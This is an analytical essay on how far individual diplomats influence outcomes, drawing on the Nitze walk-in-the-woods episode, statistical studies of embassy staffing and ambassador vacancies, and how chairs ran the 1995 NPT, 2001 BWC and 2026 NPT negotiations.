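Nitze was 75, had worked on nuclear policy since the 1940s and had little patience with the bureaucracy. He feared that public opposition would stop the European allies from accepting the new missiles, leaving the United States with nothing to trade. So he wrote four papers without showing them to the White House or the State Department, and in mid-July 1982 he went through them with Kvitsinsky during a walk in the hills near Geneva. The last paper listed fifteen elements of a possible deal.

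The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy a limited number of cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s sharply. Thomas Graham, a lawyer on Nitze's delegation, recalled that the two forces would have been equal in number and that British and French missiles would not have counted, although Moscow had until then insisted on counting them.

It is not entirely clear that Nitze exceeded his instructions, although he is often said to have done so. He later said that President Reagan had authorised him to explore any possibility of significant movement with Kvitsinsky. But Reagan had also told him that even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many, and a written package that left missiles on both sides was hard to reconcile with that. Richard Boverie, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, thought that Nitze had "gone far beyond his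 instructions". He warned that other officials might follow Nitze's example and that the Soviets would now doubt the zero option.

According to Graham, the deal came close to surviving. At the first high-level meeting, the Joint Chiefs favoured it and Reagan leaned towards it. Perle was out of town, and when he found out, he had Weinberger ask for a second meeting, where Weinberger attacked the proposal and Reagan turned against it. The State Department also refused its support. Swiers, who had to tell Nitze so, thought the deal was flawed because inspectors who found a hidden missile could not easily tell whether it was over the limit, whereas under the zero option any missile would be a violation. He also feared embarrassing allies who had publicly committed to zero.

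Reagan formally rejected his negotiator's offer on 15 September. The White House's *Private INF Exchange* (1982) says that the United States could not give up its fast ballistic missiles while the Soviets kept theirs. It also ordered officials not to close the private channel that the negotiator had opened.

Moscow also rejected the deal, probably because it thought it could keep all new American missiles out of Europe by holding out, as the same *Time* article suggested. Rowny recalled in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets refused first. If so, the agreement would have failed even if Washington had accepted it.

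The political scientist Robert Putnam later described this kind of bargaining as a two-level game. A negotiator has to agree on terms with the other side and also get them accepted at home, so a deal is possible only if both negotiators and the people they answer to can accept the same terms. Washington would not accept a deal that removed the Pershing II but left SS-20s in place, and Moscow would not accept one that let new American missiles into Europe. Nitze and Kvitsinsky's package did both, so the two negotiators could accept it but their governments would not.

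The American side also had to satisfy a third group, the five allies that would host the missiles, because any of them could refuse. Refusal at home to make concessions can also help a negotiator, since one who plainly cannot concede is harder to push. Reagan seems to have understood this. Graham recalled that Reagan told Nitze to inform the Soviets that the president was "one tough son of a bitch" and would not go along.

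Nitze kept his job, but Rostow, who had backed him, lost his in January 1983, and The New York Times reported that the walk was one of the reasons. In March the administration changed course and offered an interim agreement with equal numbers of warheads above zero. The offer partly adopted Nitze's approach, though it kept some Pershing IIs. His biographer treats it as that approach becoming official policy, but allied pressure explains the change at least as well. Even Margaret Thatcher, one of the zero option's firmest supporters, had begun to talk of balanced numbers if zero proved impossible. The Soviets rejected the offer at every level the Americans suggested between 50 and 450 warheads, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). They walked out in November when the American missiles began to arrive.

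Four years later the zero option, which many officials had considered a way of sabotaging the talks, became the basis of the INF Treaty. The agency attributes this to American persistence and allied solidarity, and ADST adds Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. Rowny argued that Nitze's deal would have prevented a satisfactory treaty. Graham thought it would have resolved the matter in 1982 on very good terms. Nobody can settle this disagreement, because the deal would have reduced the danger sooner than the treaty did, but by less. The walk in the woods is therefore a poor example of foolish superiors overruling a wise diplomat, though people often tell it that way.

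### Where individual diplomats have more room

Nitze is an extreme case, since most diplomats never draft a secret treaty. Nicola Chelotti's *Individuals, Disaggregation of the State, and Negotiation Tactics* (2024) offers better evidence on ordinary negotiators. It studied diplomats who negotiate the European Union's foreign policy, using 138 questionnaires and 17 interviews, and tested whether their experience, style and sense of identity helped explain their tactics.

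Personal traits strongly influenced whether negotiators used persuasion or showed flexibility in their delegation's position. They mattered much less when a tactic committed the state openly and significantly, such as threatening or using a veto. Chelotti thinks diplomats gained this freedom when politicians left decisions to officials, and officials in the capital then left them to the negotiators.

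This fits the INF story well, since Nitze could choose how to argue, whom to consult and what to explore, but could not commit the United States to giving up a missile. The study is limited as evidence for the second premise in two ways. First, EU members negotiate with each other constantly and on fairly friendly terms, so their diplomats probably have more freedom than an American facing a Russian. Second, the study explains tactics, which may not change results. Chelotti notes in *Transgovernmental Networks and Intergovernmental Outputs?* that Brussels diplomats deal with each other directly and autonomously, yet what they produce often reflects the lowest common denominator of their governments' positions.

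In 1972 the political scientist Stephen Krasner made a more general objection to explaining foreign policy by bargaining among officials. He argued that presidents choose the senior officials, decide whom to listen to and can overrule any of them, so officials get their way only on matters the president neglects. Researchers have since tested the role of leaders' attention statistically.

The Reagan disputes support Krasner up to a point. Talbott wrote that Reagan "paid little attention to arms-control policy" and found its details annoying, which helps explain how an assistant secretary could write the American position. Once the walk-in-the-woods proposal reached Reagan, his decision ended it. But he had leaned one way on the proposal before Perle returned to town and the other way afterward, which suggests that even a leader who pays attention depends on other people to describe the choices.

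Krasner's argument is partly encouraging for someone considering this career, because it implies that diplomats have the most freedom on subjects that leaders find dull. Verifying a biological weapons ban is plausibly one of them. But the same leaders must eventually spend money, accept inspectors or overrule a ministry, and a diplomat who has benefited from their inattention may then struggle to get their approval.

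Nitze's later career suggests a way around this. After 1984 he worked directly for Haig's successor, George Shultz, and used that position to press for a broad agreement on offensive and defensive weapons. *The Strategic Concept* describes this as his most significant period in government since the Truman years.

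## What statistical studies find about diplomats' influence

If Krasner was right that officials get their way only on matters the president neglects, the quality of a country's diplomats should matter more when its leader is busy with other matters. Malis and Thrall (2025) tested this on nearly three decades of American agreements in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*. Their paper is probably the best statistical evidence on the second premise, although most of the agreements are far more ordinary than arms control treaties.

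### Why influence is hard to measure

Counting the agreements that strong and weak embassies produce doesn't show how much diplomats matter, because governments choose where to send people. Malis and Thrall found that countries with big economies and a lot of American trade have larger US embassies with more experienced officers. Those countries would probably sign more agreements with Washington whoever staffed the embassies. The bias can also run the other way. If a foreign ministry sends its best people where relations are worst, able diplomats will have poor records, just as surgeons who take the hardest cases lose more patients.

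A second problem is that prevented crises can leave no public record. When an ambassador talks a minister out of seizing an American factory, for example, both governments may prefer to keep the conversation private.

Researchers get around the first problem by looking for changes in diplomats' influence that are unrelated to the host country, such as an American election or the end of an ambassador's normal term. They get around the second by counting things that leave a record, such as signed agreements, armed incidents, exports and legal claims. As a result, a person worried about nuclear war has to extrapolate from studies of subjects such as salmon disputes and tax treaties.

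### What embassies do while the president campaigns

Malis and Thrall used personnel data that they and David Lindsey had collected from more than 150 State Department directories. The directories list each embassy's ambassador, deputy and section heads, along with its attachés, who represent other agencies such as the Defense Department. Malis and Thrall reconstructed each officer's career by following names from one edition to the next. They then calculated four measures of each embassy's capacity for every half-year: the number of officers listed, and the average time that the leading diplomats had spent in the post, in the region and in the service.

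Malis and Thrall compared these measures with more than 5,000 executive agreements that the United States signed with individual countries between 1989 and 2016. About 95 per cent of American international agreements take this form, and diplomats in the field do much of the work on them. Of the 1,393 agreements whose signers Malis and Thrall identified, embassy staff had signed 48 per cent. Embassy staff probably negotiated a larger share, since senior officials often sign what junior ones have negotiated.

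To find periods of presidential inattention, Malis and Thrall used the second half of each year in which a president was running for re-election (1992, 1996, 2004 and 2012). Earlier research on presidents' daily diaries had shown that they spend much less time on foreign policy in those months, and Malis and Thrall found that they also travel abroad least then. The principal–agent problem should be worst in these periods, because diplomats tend to want agreements with their host country more than Washington does. Agreements can also help diplomats' careers. Constance Freeman, a former economic officer, recalled that work on a tax treaty in India had led to a promotion.

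The regression is

$$Y_{it} = \beta C_{it} + \delta\,(C_{it} \times R_t) + \gamma_1 X_{it} + \gamma_2\,(X_{it} \times R_t) + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*Y* is the number of agreements signed with country *i* in half-year *t*, and *C* is the capacity of the embassy there. *R* equals 1 in a re-election half-year and 0 otherwise. *X* stands for other facts about the country, such as its population, its income and how democratic it is. α accounts for permanent differences between countries, τ accounts for anything that affects all countries in the same half-year, and ε is whatever remains. The coefficient β measures the relationship between capacity and agreements outside re-election half-years. Malis and Thrall are interested in δ, which measures how much stronger that relationship becomes during a re-election campaign.

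Statisticians call this design a factorial difference-in-differences. It compares the gap between embassies with more and less capacity during a campaign with the same gap at other times. An ordinary difference-in-differences would compare countries that the campaign affected with countries that it did not, before and after it began, but a campaign distracts the White House from every country at once. Suppose that a well-staffed embassy signs 0.7 agreements in an ordinary half-year and a thinly staffed one signs 0.4. That gap of 0.3 may exist only because the first embassy is in a more important country. If the gap grows to 0.48 during a campaign, the country's importance can explain the extra 0.18 only if importance affects the number of agreements more during campaigns than at other times.

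The design works only if any hidden advantage of the better-staffed embassies stays the same during a campaign. This is plausible because fewer officers change posts in those months, which suggests that Washington is not moving its best people around for the election. Malis and Thrall also ran 44 checks on whether the link between capacity and other characteristics of a country shifted during campaigns. Five were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two.

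The main result is close to the invented example. During re-election periods, having seven more embassy officers (about one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.18 more agreements per half-year than the same staffing difference was at other times. Malis and Thrall call this 18 percentage points, and the average is 0.52 agreements per country per half-year. Measures based on officers' careers showed smaller effects of 8 to 15 points, and overall length of service mattered somewhat more than experience in the region.

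The effect would be modest at an embassy of average output, which signs about one agreement a year. Seven more officers would produce one additional agreement for every five or six re-election campaigns, or once in more than twenty years, on top of whatever they added in ordinary periods. Across the whole service, the effect would be large. If embassies in all 165 countries had seven more officers each, the estimate implies about 30 more agreements in a single half-year, when the usual total is about 86. That is one more agreement for every forty additional officers. The same arithmetic would apply to losses, such as the 20 per cent cut in the Foreign Service that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced early in his tenure, according to Nealer (2026) in *Scowcroft Group Snapshot*.

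These figures describe how much the effect of staffing grows during a campaign, not its whole effect, and the design cannot show what an extra officer achieves in a normal year. The gap between strong and weak embassies would also widen by the same amount whether strong embassies signed more agreements or weak ones, without help from Washington, signed fewer.

The evidence counts against two other explanations. One is that a president might want agreements to show to voters, and might give the job to the best embassies. But the effect came from subjects such as defence, science and law enforcement, and hardly at all from trade, tax and aviation, where there are more favours to hand out. The other is that an administration might hurry to finish agreements before a successor could drop them. In that case, staffing should matter at least as much when a president is about to leave office for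 good, but Malis and Thrall found no such increase.

That last comparison rests on two elections of each kind, and the whole paper rests on four re-election campaigns. The paper has 6,718 observations, but each campaign affects all countries at once, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the observations were independent. The result also holds for 2001–2016 alone, so it doesn't only reflect the unusual months after the Soviet collapse.

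### Specialists and time in post

The result on attachés is more useful for someone deciding whether to specialise. Malis and Thrall split the agreements into nine fields, including health, science, aviation and military affairs, and checked whether each embassy had an attaché for each field. In an average half-year, the chance that a country and the United States signed any agreement in a given field was about 4.6 per cent. Having the right attaché raised that chance by a further 1 to 1.3 percentage points during re-election campaigns. The lower estimate comes from comparing fields within the same embassy in the same half-year, so neither a friendly host government nor a talented ambassador can account for it. However, it is less certain than the higher estimate because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

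This is decent evidence that expertise changes what embassies work on, but it doesn't separate the effect of the specialist's knowledge from that of other things an attaché brings, such as a home agency in Washington with a budget and an interest in the subject.

Time in post, by contrast, made no clear difference. Embassy teams that had been together longer appeared to do better, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell us much. The average may also hide opposite effects, because in the fullest version of the analysis, teams that had been in place longer signed more non-economic agreements during campaigns and fewer economic ones. Malis and Thrall have no explanation for this, and with so many regressions it could be chance.

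### When there is no ambassador

American ambassadors usually leave after about three years, and their successors often arrive months later. In the meantime, a career officer runs the embassy with the same legal powers but less influence in Washington. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, argues that this difference in influence matters because a foreign government will accept a quiet compromise only if it believes the American diplomat can deliver what they promise.

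Malis studied militarised disputes between the United States and other countries, meaning threats, displays or uses of force short of war. Among countries with normal diplomatic relations, a dispute began in 0.97 per cent of years without a change of ambassador and in 1.90 per cent of years with one. This difference alone is weak evidence that changing ambassadors causes disputes, since a government may withdraw its ambassador because it expects one.

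Because of the three-year rotation, a country whose ambassador arrived in 2001 is more likely to lose that ambassador in 2004, whatever happens between the two governments that year. An arrival three years earlier raised the chance of a turnover by about 25 percentage points. Malis used a method called instrumental variables to estimate the effect of only those turnovers that the calendar predicted. A turnover added 2.2 percentage points to the risk of a dispute, or about one more dispute for every 45 turnovers. The estimate is imprecise, and anything from almost no effect to double that figure would fit the data. But the pattern appears in the third year after an arrival and not in the second or fourth, which is hard to explain except by the rotation.

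Most of these disputes are far from catastrophic. In 1994, when Canada objected to American salmon fishing, US ambassador James Blanchard persuaded the White House to cap the catch. Blanchard left in the spring of 1996, and the post stayed empty into the following year. In May 1997 the Canadian coast guard made a series of armed seizures of American fishing boats, which counts as a militarised dispute. Three of the four such disputes between the two countries from 1979 to 1997 coincided with a change of ambassador.

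The situation in Egypt in 1964 was more dangerous. President Nasser badly needed American food aid, but the agreement that supplied it was due to expire, and talks on a renewal had not begun two months after the American ambassador left. The new ambassador, Lucius Battle, had never served in the region and had not yet held substantive talks with Nasser when Egypt shot down an American oil company's plane, killing both pilots. Malis interprets the attack as an attempt to force Washington to act. Nasser also faced economic trouble at home, the loss of his Soviet patron Khrushchev and hostility in Congress, so the vacancy was at most one cause among several.

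*Commercial Diplomacy and Political Risk* (Gertz, 2017) describes a way to detect diplomatic successes that leave no record. When a foreign government breaks a contract with an American company, the American ambassador may settle the matter privately. If that fails, the company can file for international arbitration, which is slow and expensive but often public. So if ambassadors do settle disputes, companies should file for arbitration more often when the ambassador's post is vacant.

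Gertz counted 112 arbitrations that American investors brought against developing countries between 2000 and 2013. Investors filed 26 per cent more often while the post of ambassador was vacant. After adjusting for the investment climate and other factors, Gertz estimated that a country with an American investment treaty would face 0.17 claims in a year with an ambassador always present and 0.34 in a year with the post vacant 90 per cent of the time. This doubling is a rough estimate, because only 23 of the claims fell during vacancies. The effect appeared only where the rule of law was weak, which is plausible because an ambassador is unlikely to change much where officials apply the rules impartially.

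Trade shows a similar pattern. Malis estimated that an ambassador turnover reduced American exports to the host country by about 10 per cent, though the estimate from a simpler regression was nearer 2 per cent. Ahmed and Slaski (2022) used monthly data over 50 years and found that vacancies reduced US exports but not imports, which is consistent with ambassadors helping American sellers.

Together these papers are fairly good evidence that having an ambassador in place matters, but they provide much less evidence about whether it matters who the ambassador is, which the third premise depends on.

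### Political appointees and career diplomats

Comparing types of ambassador comes closer to that question, and here the results are awkward for anyone who thinks professional training is what counts.

Malis reports that the effects on conflict and exports came mainly from the departures of career ambassadors, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Political appointees often leave when the president does, so their arrival date is a poor predictor of when they will leave. An appointee's arrival raised the chance of a turnover three years later by 9 percentage points, compared with 31 for a career ambassador's. Dividing each group's effect on disputes by its effect on turnover gives roughly 2 percentage points per turnover for both, though the margin of error for appointees is huge. Malis also warns that presidents may send appointees to countries where the ambassador matters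 less.

MacDonald (2021) compared political appointees with career diplomats, using data on 2,730 American ambassadors from 1946 to 2014. Because appointees tend to go to rich, peaceful countries, MacDonald matched countries that had a similar estimated risk of a crisis with the United States. Those with political appointees had fewer militarised disputes. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, MacDonald adds that appointees with a background in politics or the military did better than those from business or law, and that personal ties to the president were also associated with fewer crises. Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, so the study does not establish that political appointees keep the peace better than career diplomats, but it offers little evidence that they do worse.

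One explanation is that foreign governments care whether an ambassador can speak for the president. In *Just Patronage?*, Goldfien (2024) argues that presidents accept less expertise in exchange for ambassadors they know well, and finds that they often give important posts to relative amateurs even after accounting for the posts' value as rewards. His data, which run from Reagan to Trump, show whom presidents choose but not whether those choices work.

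Career ambassadors do better on other measures. MacDonald cites a study of State Department inspection reports in which appointees performed worse overall, including on the quality of their embassies' reporting. He suggests that career officers may only be better at pleasing inspectors from their own department. That may explain part of the difference, but accurate reporting is a large part of an embassy's job, and a count of disputes would not measure it.

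Diplomats can also use their influence for narrow interests. Kim and Fu (2025), in *Bringing Home the Bacon*, examined ambassadors who had been governors or legislators, and found that exports from their home states to the host country rose by about ten percentage points compared with other states' exports. These ambassadors clearly had influence, but much of their effort seems to have gone to helping their former constituents.

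### What carries over to weapons agreements

Defence is the largest subject in Malis and Thrall's data, with 1,635 agreements, but most of these cover matters such as military supplies, training and the legal status of troops abroad. Each agreement counts equally, so an arrangement for sharing supplies has the same weight as a limit on missiles. The method therefore cannot show whether good diplomats produce better limits on missiles.

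Leaders' attention is a bigger obstacle. The main finding is that staffing matters more when the president is paying less attention, and presidents usually pay close attention to Russian nuclear forces. They also tend to send special teams to negotiate major treaties, bypassing the embassy. Even on minor subjects, diplomats can suddenly lose their freedom to act. In the late 1960s, Michael Ely, an economic officer in Algeria, could not get clear instructions from Washington, so he negotiated a $28 million commodities agreement on his own initiative. Shortly before the signing, Algeria seized an American's farm, which drew political attention to the country, and the deal never took effect. An agreement that limits weapons will nearly always attract such attention before anyone signs it. Diplomats may have more effect earlier, by influencing which problems leaders notice. Malis (2023) found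 that differences among officials affect how much time and attention different foreign policy issues receive, as measured by presidential orders, agreements and travel.

The results apply best to routine nonproliferation work. The data include 273 nonproliferation agreements, and embassy staff signed two-thirds of the 27 whose signatories Malis and Thrall could identify. The sample is small, but it suggests that ordinary diplomats handle many of these agreements themselves, under much the same conditions as agreements on tax or policing. An officer who knows the subject could plausibly have an effect of the size the attaché results imply. That effect would be small at any one embassy but worthwhile across many.

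This evidence applies less directly to multilateral talks, because every study here concerns the United States and one other government at a time. Presidents probably pay little attention to the biological weapons talks in Geneva, much as they pay little attention to embassies during a re-election campaign. But an embassy needs to persuade only one host government, while a delegation in Geneva has to persuade every state that might object. The delegation's skill does nothing to loosen the instructions other delegations get from their governments.

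## What the chair of a negotiation can do

The diplomat who chairs a negotiation deals with every delegation and can shape what they discuss, with whom and in what words. Chairs cannot change the instructions that governments give their delegates, and under a consensus rule they cannot override an objection. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other arms control specialists and concluded that a partisan or incompetent chair makes progress impossible in most circumstances, but also that states act on their own interests whoever the chair is. Three conferences, in 1995, 2001 and 2026, give some idea of how much a good chair can achieve when those interests conflict.

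### The chair's powers

A chair's power is mostly over procedure, including the order in which subjects are discussed. Ambassador Meyer, who chairs the biological weapons talks in Geneva, set aside three of the worst disputes in August 2026, including one over economic sanctions, so that delegates could settle easier paragraphs first. In February he had limited each delegation to three minutes on a paragraph, with two more minutes if someone proposed new wording, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). Postponing the hardest subjects helps delegates agree on more text, but leaves those subjects for when the least time remains.

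Chairs also decide who meets in small groups. Meyer divided the remaining disputes into seven clusters, put one or two countries in charge of each active group, and often asked delegations that disagreed, such as France and Sweden, to write a compromise together. Small groups are quicker than the plenary, the full meeting of all delegations, but they are hard on small countries, because some have only one delegate present and cannot follow several groups at once, as CBW Events noted.

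In private consultations, delegates can tell the chair which objections they might drop without abandoning a public position. A chair who consults well therefore knows more than any single delegation about what deal might be possible. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided over the 1995 NPT conference, spoke to every delegation that had not declared its view in the opening debate. By his own account in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005), he learned that most states would accept a permanent treaty but that many also wanted more nuclear disarmament.

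The chair can write a draft agreement, known as a chair's text, and offer it as the basis for a deal. It usually replaces a "rolling text", to which delegations have added their own proposals. With a rolling text, a delegation can keep defending its own wording, but with a chair's text it has to explain why it wants to reopen a compromise that others may accept. Choosing when to release the text is difficult. An early draft gives governments time to negotiate but also time to remove whatever they dislike, while a late one may leave officials in capitals no time to approve it.

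Finally, the chair decides when to ask for agreement. Chairs normally ask if anyone objects and, if nobody does, bring down the gavel. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls formally tabling a text one of a president's most powerful tools, because it forces the remaining opponents to object in front of everyone.

### Square brackets and deliberate ambiguity

Suppose that delegates are negotiating inspections of laboratories and have got as far as this invented sentence:

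> States [shall] [should] allow inspectors to visit [all] [declared] laboratories [without delay].

"Shall" creates an obligation, while "should" only makes a recommendation. "Declared" would limit visits to laboratories that a government has itself reported. Delegates have two choices at each of the first two places and can keep or delete "without delay", so the sentence has eight possible versions. In a real case from 1995, a committee produced eight versions of one paragraph about stationing nuclear weapons abroad.

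A chair can remove these brackets by arranging trades between delegations. The delegation that wants strong inspections might get "shall" if its opponents get "declared", and both might drop the argument about delay. The chair could also use vague wording, such as states "shall give inspectors appropriate access to relevant laboratories". Each government can then tell people at home that "relevant" means what it wanted, but the dispute will return when inspectors arrive at a laboratory that the host government considers irrelevant.

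Deliberately ambiguous wording is therefore safer in a statement of aims than in rules for inspectors. It can also help a government accept a decision it dislikes, as Dhanapala showed in 1995.

### How the NPT became permanent

The NPT required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, after the United States and its allies had campaigned for years for an indefinite extension. Many states without nuclear weapons feared that an indefinite extension would reduce their leverage, since the nuclear powers had more reason to disarm if the treaty might otherwise end. Dhanapala shared this fear and would have preferred 25-year extensions that renewed automatically unless a majority voted against them.

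By the 5 May deadline, delegates had three proposals. Canada proposed an indefinite extension without conditions, on behalf of 103 states, with eight more joining later. Mexico also wanted an indefinite extension, but linked it to disarmament goals. Indonesia and ten other states wanted the renewable 25-year periods. Canada's proposal clearly had majority support among the 175 states attending, but Dhanapala thought that a divided vote would suggest that many members lacked confidence in the treaty. The delegations also had not agreed on how to vote. The non-aligned countries, a group of more than 100 mostly developing states, wanted a secret ballot to protect their members from pressure, while the Western and Eastern European groups wanted an open one.

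South Africa, which had recently given up its own nuclear weapons, provided much of the compromise. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, announced support in principle for an indefinite extension and proposed principles as a "yardstick" for judging whether states kept their promises. Dhanapala asked the South African delegation to start drafting, then worked on the texts with a private group of 25 states. He left out Finland and Argentina, despite their good records on nonproliferation, to keep the group small enough for a real discussion.

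The result was a package of three decisions. The first strengthened the five-yearly review conferences, partly by giving the preparatory meetings substantive work. The second set out principles and objectives, including a nuclear test ban treaty by the end of 1996, early talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The third extended the treaty indefinitely and was legally binding, while the first two were political commitments.

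The large powers secured most of the votes, some of them by pressuring smaller countries. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, later said that "powerful countries often exert pressure over important issues". They also made concessions. The United States had moved towards supporting a test ban, and six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on security assurances for states without nuclear weapons. The resolution fell short of the binding promise that many of those states wanted.

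Dhanapala's main contribution to the wording was to delete the words "by consensus". His draft of 7 May said that the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority favoured an indefinite extension. Some governments accepted that the majority existed but did not want to appear to be part of a consensus for extension, so he removed the phrase. The final decision extended the treaty because "a majority exists", which opponents could hardly deny.

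The package nearly failed over the Middle East. On 9 May, fourteen Arab states introduced a resolution calling on Israel by name to join the treaty. The conference had no consensus for naming Israel, and Egypt's ambassador asked Dhanapala to find a solution. Dhanapala delayed the decision by a day and borrowed a committee's phrase, "those remaining States not Parties to the Treaty". When the Arab states would not sponsor the new version, he got the United States, Britain and Russia to sponsor it. Arab governments maintain that they agreed to the extension because of this resolution, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference Adopts Resolution*.

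On 11 May, Dhanapala told the plenary that a vote was unnecessary and that, "if I hear no objection", he would take the three decisions as adopted. Nobody objected, but moments later Malaysia's delegate stated "categorically" that there was no consensus for an indefinite extension and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Syria's delegate said that his country could not agree to the extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Both speeches are in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Neither delegate supported the extension, but Dhanapala only needed them not to object before he declared it adopted.

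But Dhanapala failed to get agreement on the conference's other product, a declaration reviewing how well states had kept the treaty. On the last evening, 19 paragraphs about disarmament still had brackets around disputed text. He tried moving the disputed statements into a separate part of the final document, which had saved the 1985 conference, but delegates would not agree to that either. One explanation is that governments had moved their senior diplomats into his private group and left the disarmament committee "orphaned". Dhanapala thought that the nuclear powers and the non-aligned countries had both decided that no declaration was better than a weak one.

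### Tóth's text on biological weapons

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen compliance with the ban. By 2001 their working draft had grown to 343 pages, full of brackets marking disputed wording. One version published by the United Nations listed rival versions of the opening provisions, with more brackets inside them.

The chair, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had been consulting delegations privately since July 2000. On 30 March 2001 he released his own 210-page text, with proposed answers to every open question. It had three main kinds of measure, as the Arms Control Association summarised:

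- Governments would declare the laboratories and activities that posed the greatest potential threat.
- International staff would visit declared sites, some of them chosen at random, and could make further visits to clear up questions about a declaration.
- A state that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation, either at a facility or in the field after a suspected attack.

The session that considered the text in April and May ended with applause, though some delegations had reservations (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. Washington File (2001), a US government news service, reported him as saying that its mechanisms would not achieve their objectives and that "no modification of them" would change that. The United States also believed that the protocol would endanger its defences against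 biological attack, companies' confidential information and the arrangements countries use to control sensitive exports (Kellerhals, 2001, *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*).

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington was arguing that no acceptable level of inspection existed, because visits would reveal enough to harm the inspected country but not enough to catch a cheat. This argument has some force, since a biological weapons programme can easily pass for civilian work. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), Mahley added in 2010 that too many delegates had treated the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, a mistake he called an "albatross" around the neck of the talks. Critics, including the international relations lecturer Sims, replied that several of the American objections had no basis in Tóth's text and that rejecting it was a "stunning" mistake.

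The American rejection ended the talks, though the protocol might have failed anyway, because a few other governments were still holding out for their own demands. In December 2001, two hours before the end of that year's review conference, the United States proposed terminating the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for almost a year.

Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up the working group that Meyer now chairs. The group's draft is much less ambitious than Tóth's. It would create one body to advise on new science and another to promote international cooperation, but on verification it mainly proposes a further group to discuss the subject. Delegates still disagree about whether that group may consider legally binding measures. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned several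 passages too. That month Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". When the group's last scheduled week began in December 2026, the convention still had no verification system.

### The last day of the 2026 conference

Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese president of the 2026 NPT conference, tried to avoid a last-minute rush by circulating a draft unusually early. He then revised it four times, and it shrank from 13 pages to eight as he removed whatever someone would not accept. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he said at the end, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers, who disagreed about much else, worked together to take out specific commitments on their own weapons,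 as Flatoff and Kimball reported. American diplomats also tried to remove the draft's support for the nuclear test ban treaty, but failed because most other states insisted on keeping it.

Viet issued the last version at midnight, at the start of Friday 22 May. He had removed a paragraph on North Korea's weapons and another on the safety of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently because of Russian objections. He had also cut a paragraph about countries that host an ally's nuclear weapons. Earlier drafts would have required nuclear powers to present reports on their conduct for open discussion in every five-year cycle. In the last version, the nuclear powers were asked to present reports only once, in an undefined "private plenary".

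Only one paragraph still had brackets. It expressed concern about countries that had not complied with nuclear inspections, and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused to be singled out, and objected that Viet had dropped earlier wording that condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear facilities. Viet's search for a shorter text may have made this dispute harder to settle, because the earlier drafts had contained something for each side, while the remaining paragraph contained only what the Americans wanted.

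That morning, delegates agreed to hold the next conference in New York in 2031, after a late Dutch-led proposal to meet in 2030 failed to win support. Viet then announced that there was still no consensus and went back to private talks. When the plenary resumed at about 5 p.m., he told delegates that they were unable to agree and that he would not put the document forward.

He could have tabled the document anyway. If he had kept the sentence on Iran, Iran would have had to block the document in public, and if he had removed it, the United States probably would have blocked it. His choice of wording would therefore have decided which country was embarrassed. "I wanted to maintain my neutrality," he told reporters that evening, according to Lennon.

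Delegations kept arguing over blame after his decision. The American delegate said he would have accepted the final draft and accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage". Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of using the conference to justify their attacks, and the nuclear powers of violating their duty to disarm. Russia blamed a large group of delegations that, it said, had come to settle political scores. Six countries that campaign together for disarmament, including Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, said they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. The United States also tried to save the section on future reviews by turning it into a separate decision. Japan supported this, but China and Russia refused to accept one part of the package without the rest.

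### How much the chairs mattered

All three chairs seem to have been good at the job. Delegates applauded at the end of their first session on Tóth's text, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that every state had found Viet's process transparent and inclusive. Dhanapala's case is the most useful because he succeeded with the extension and failed with the declaration at the same conference with the same delegations.

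The best explanation is what would have happened without agreement. If the talks on the extension had failed, the question would have gone to a vote, which the supporters of an indefinite extension would almost certainly have won. Their opponents therefore had good reason to accept a package that gave them something in return. Failure in the talks on the declaration, Tóth's protocol or Viet's document would not have led to a vote. There would just have been no agreed text, and in each case at least one important government could accept that.

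Dhanapala therefore probably deserves little credit for making the NPT permanent, but he plausibly changed how it happened. Without him, the treaty might have become permanent after a bitter vote and with fewer promises attached, though South Africa would probably have offered its principles to any president. The promises had some effect. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

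A bad chair may affect a negotiation more than a good one. Isaac Ayewah of Nigeria, who chaired the 1995 disarmament committee, took an active part in its arguments, and Dhanapala thought this left him unable to act as a neutral arbiter. The other two committees agreed on nearly everything, but they had easier subjects, so the comparison is not a fair test of the chairs.

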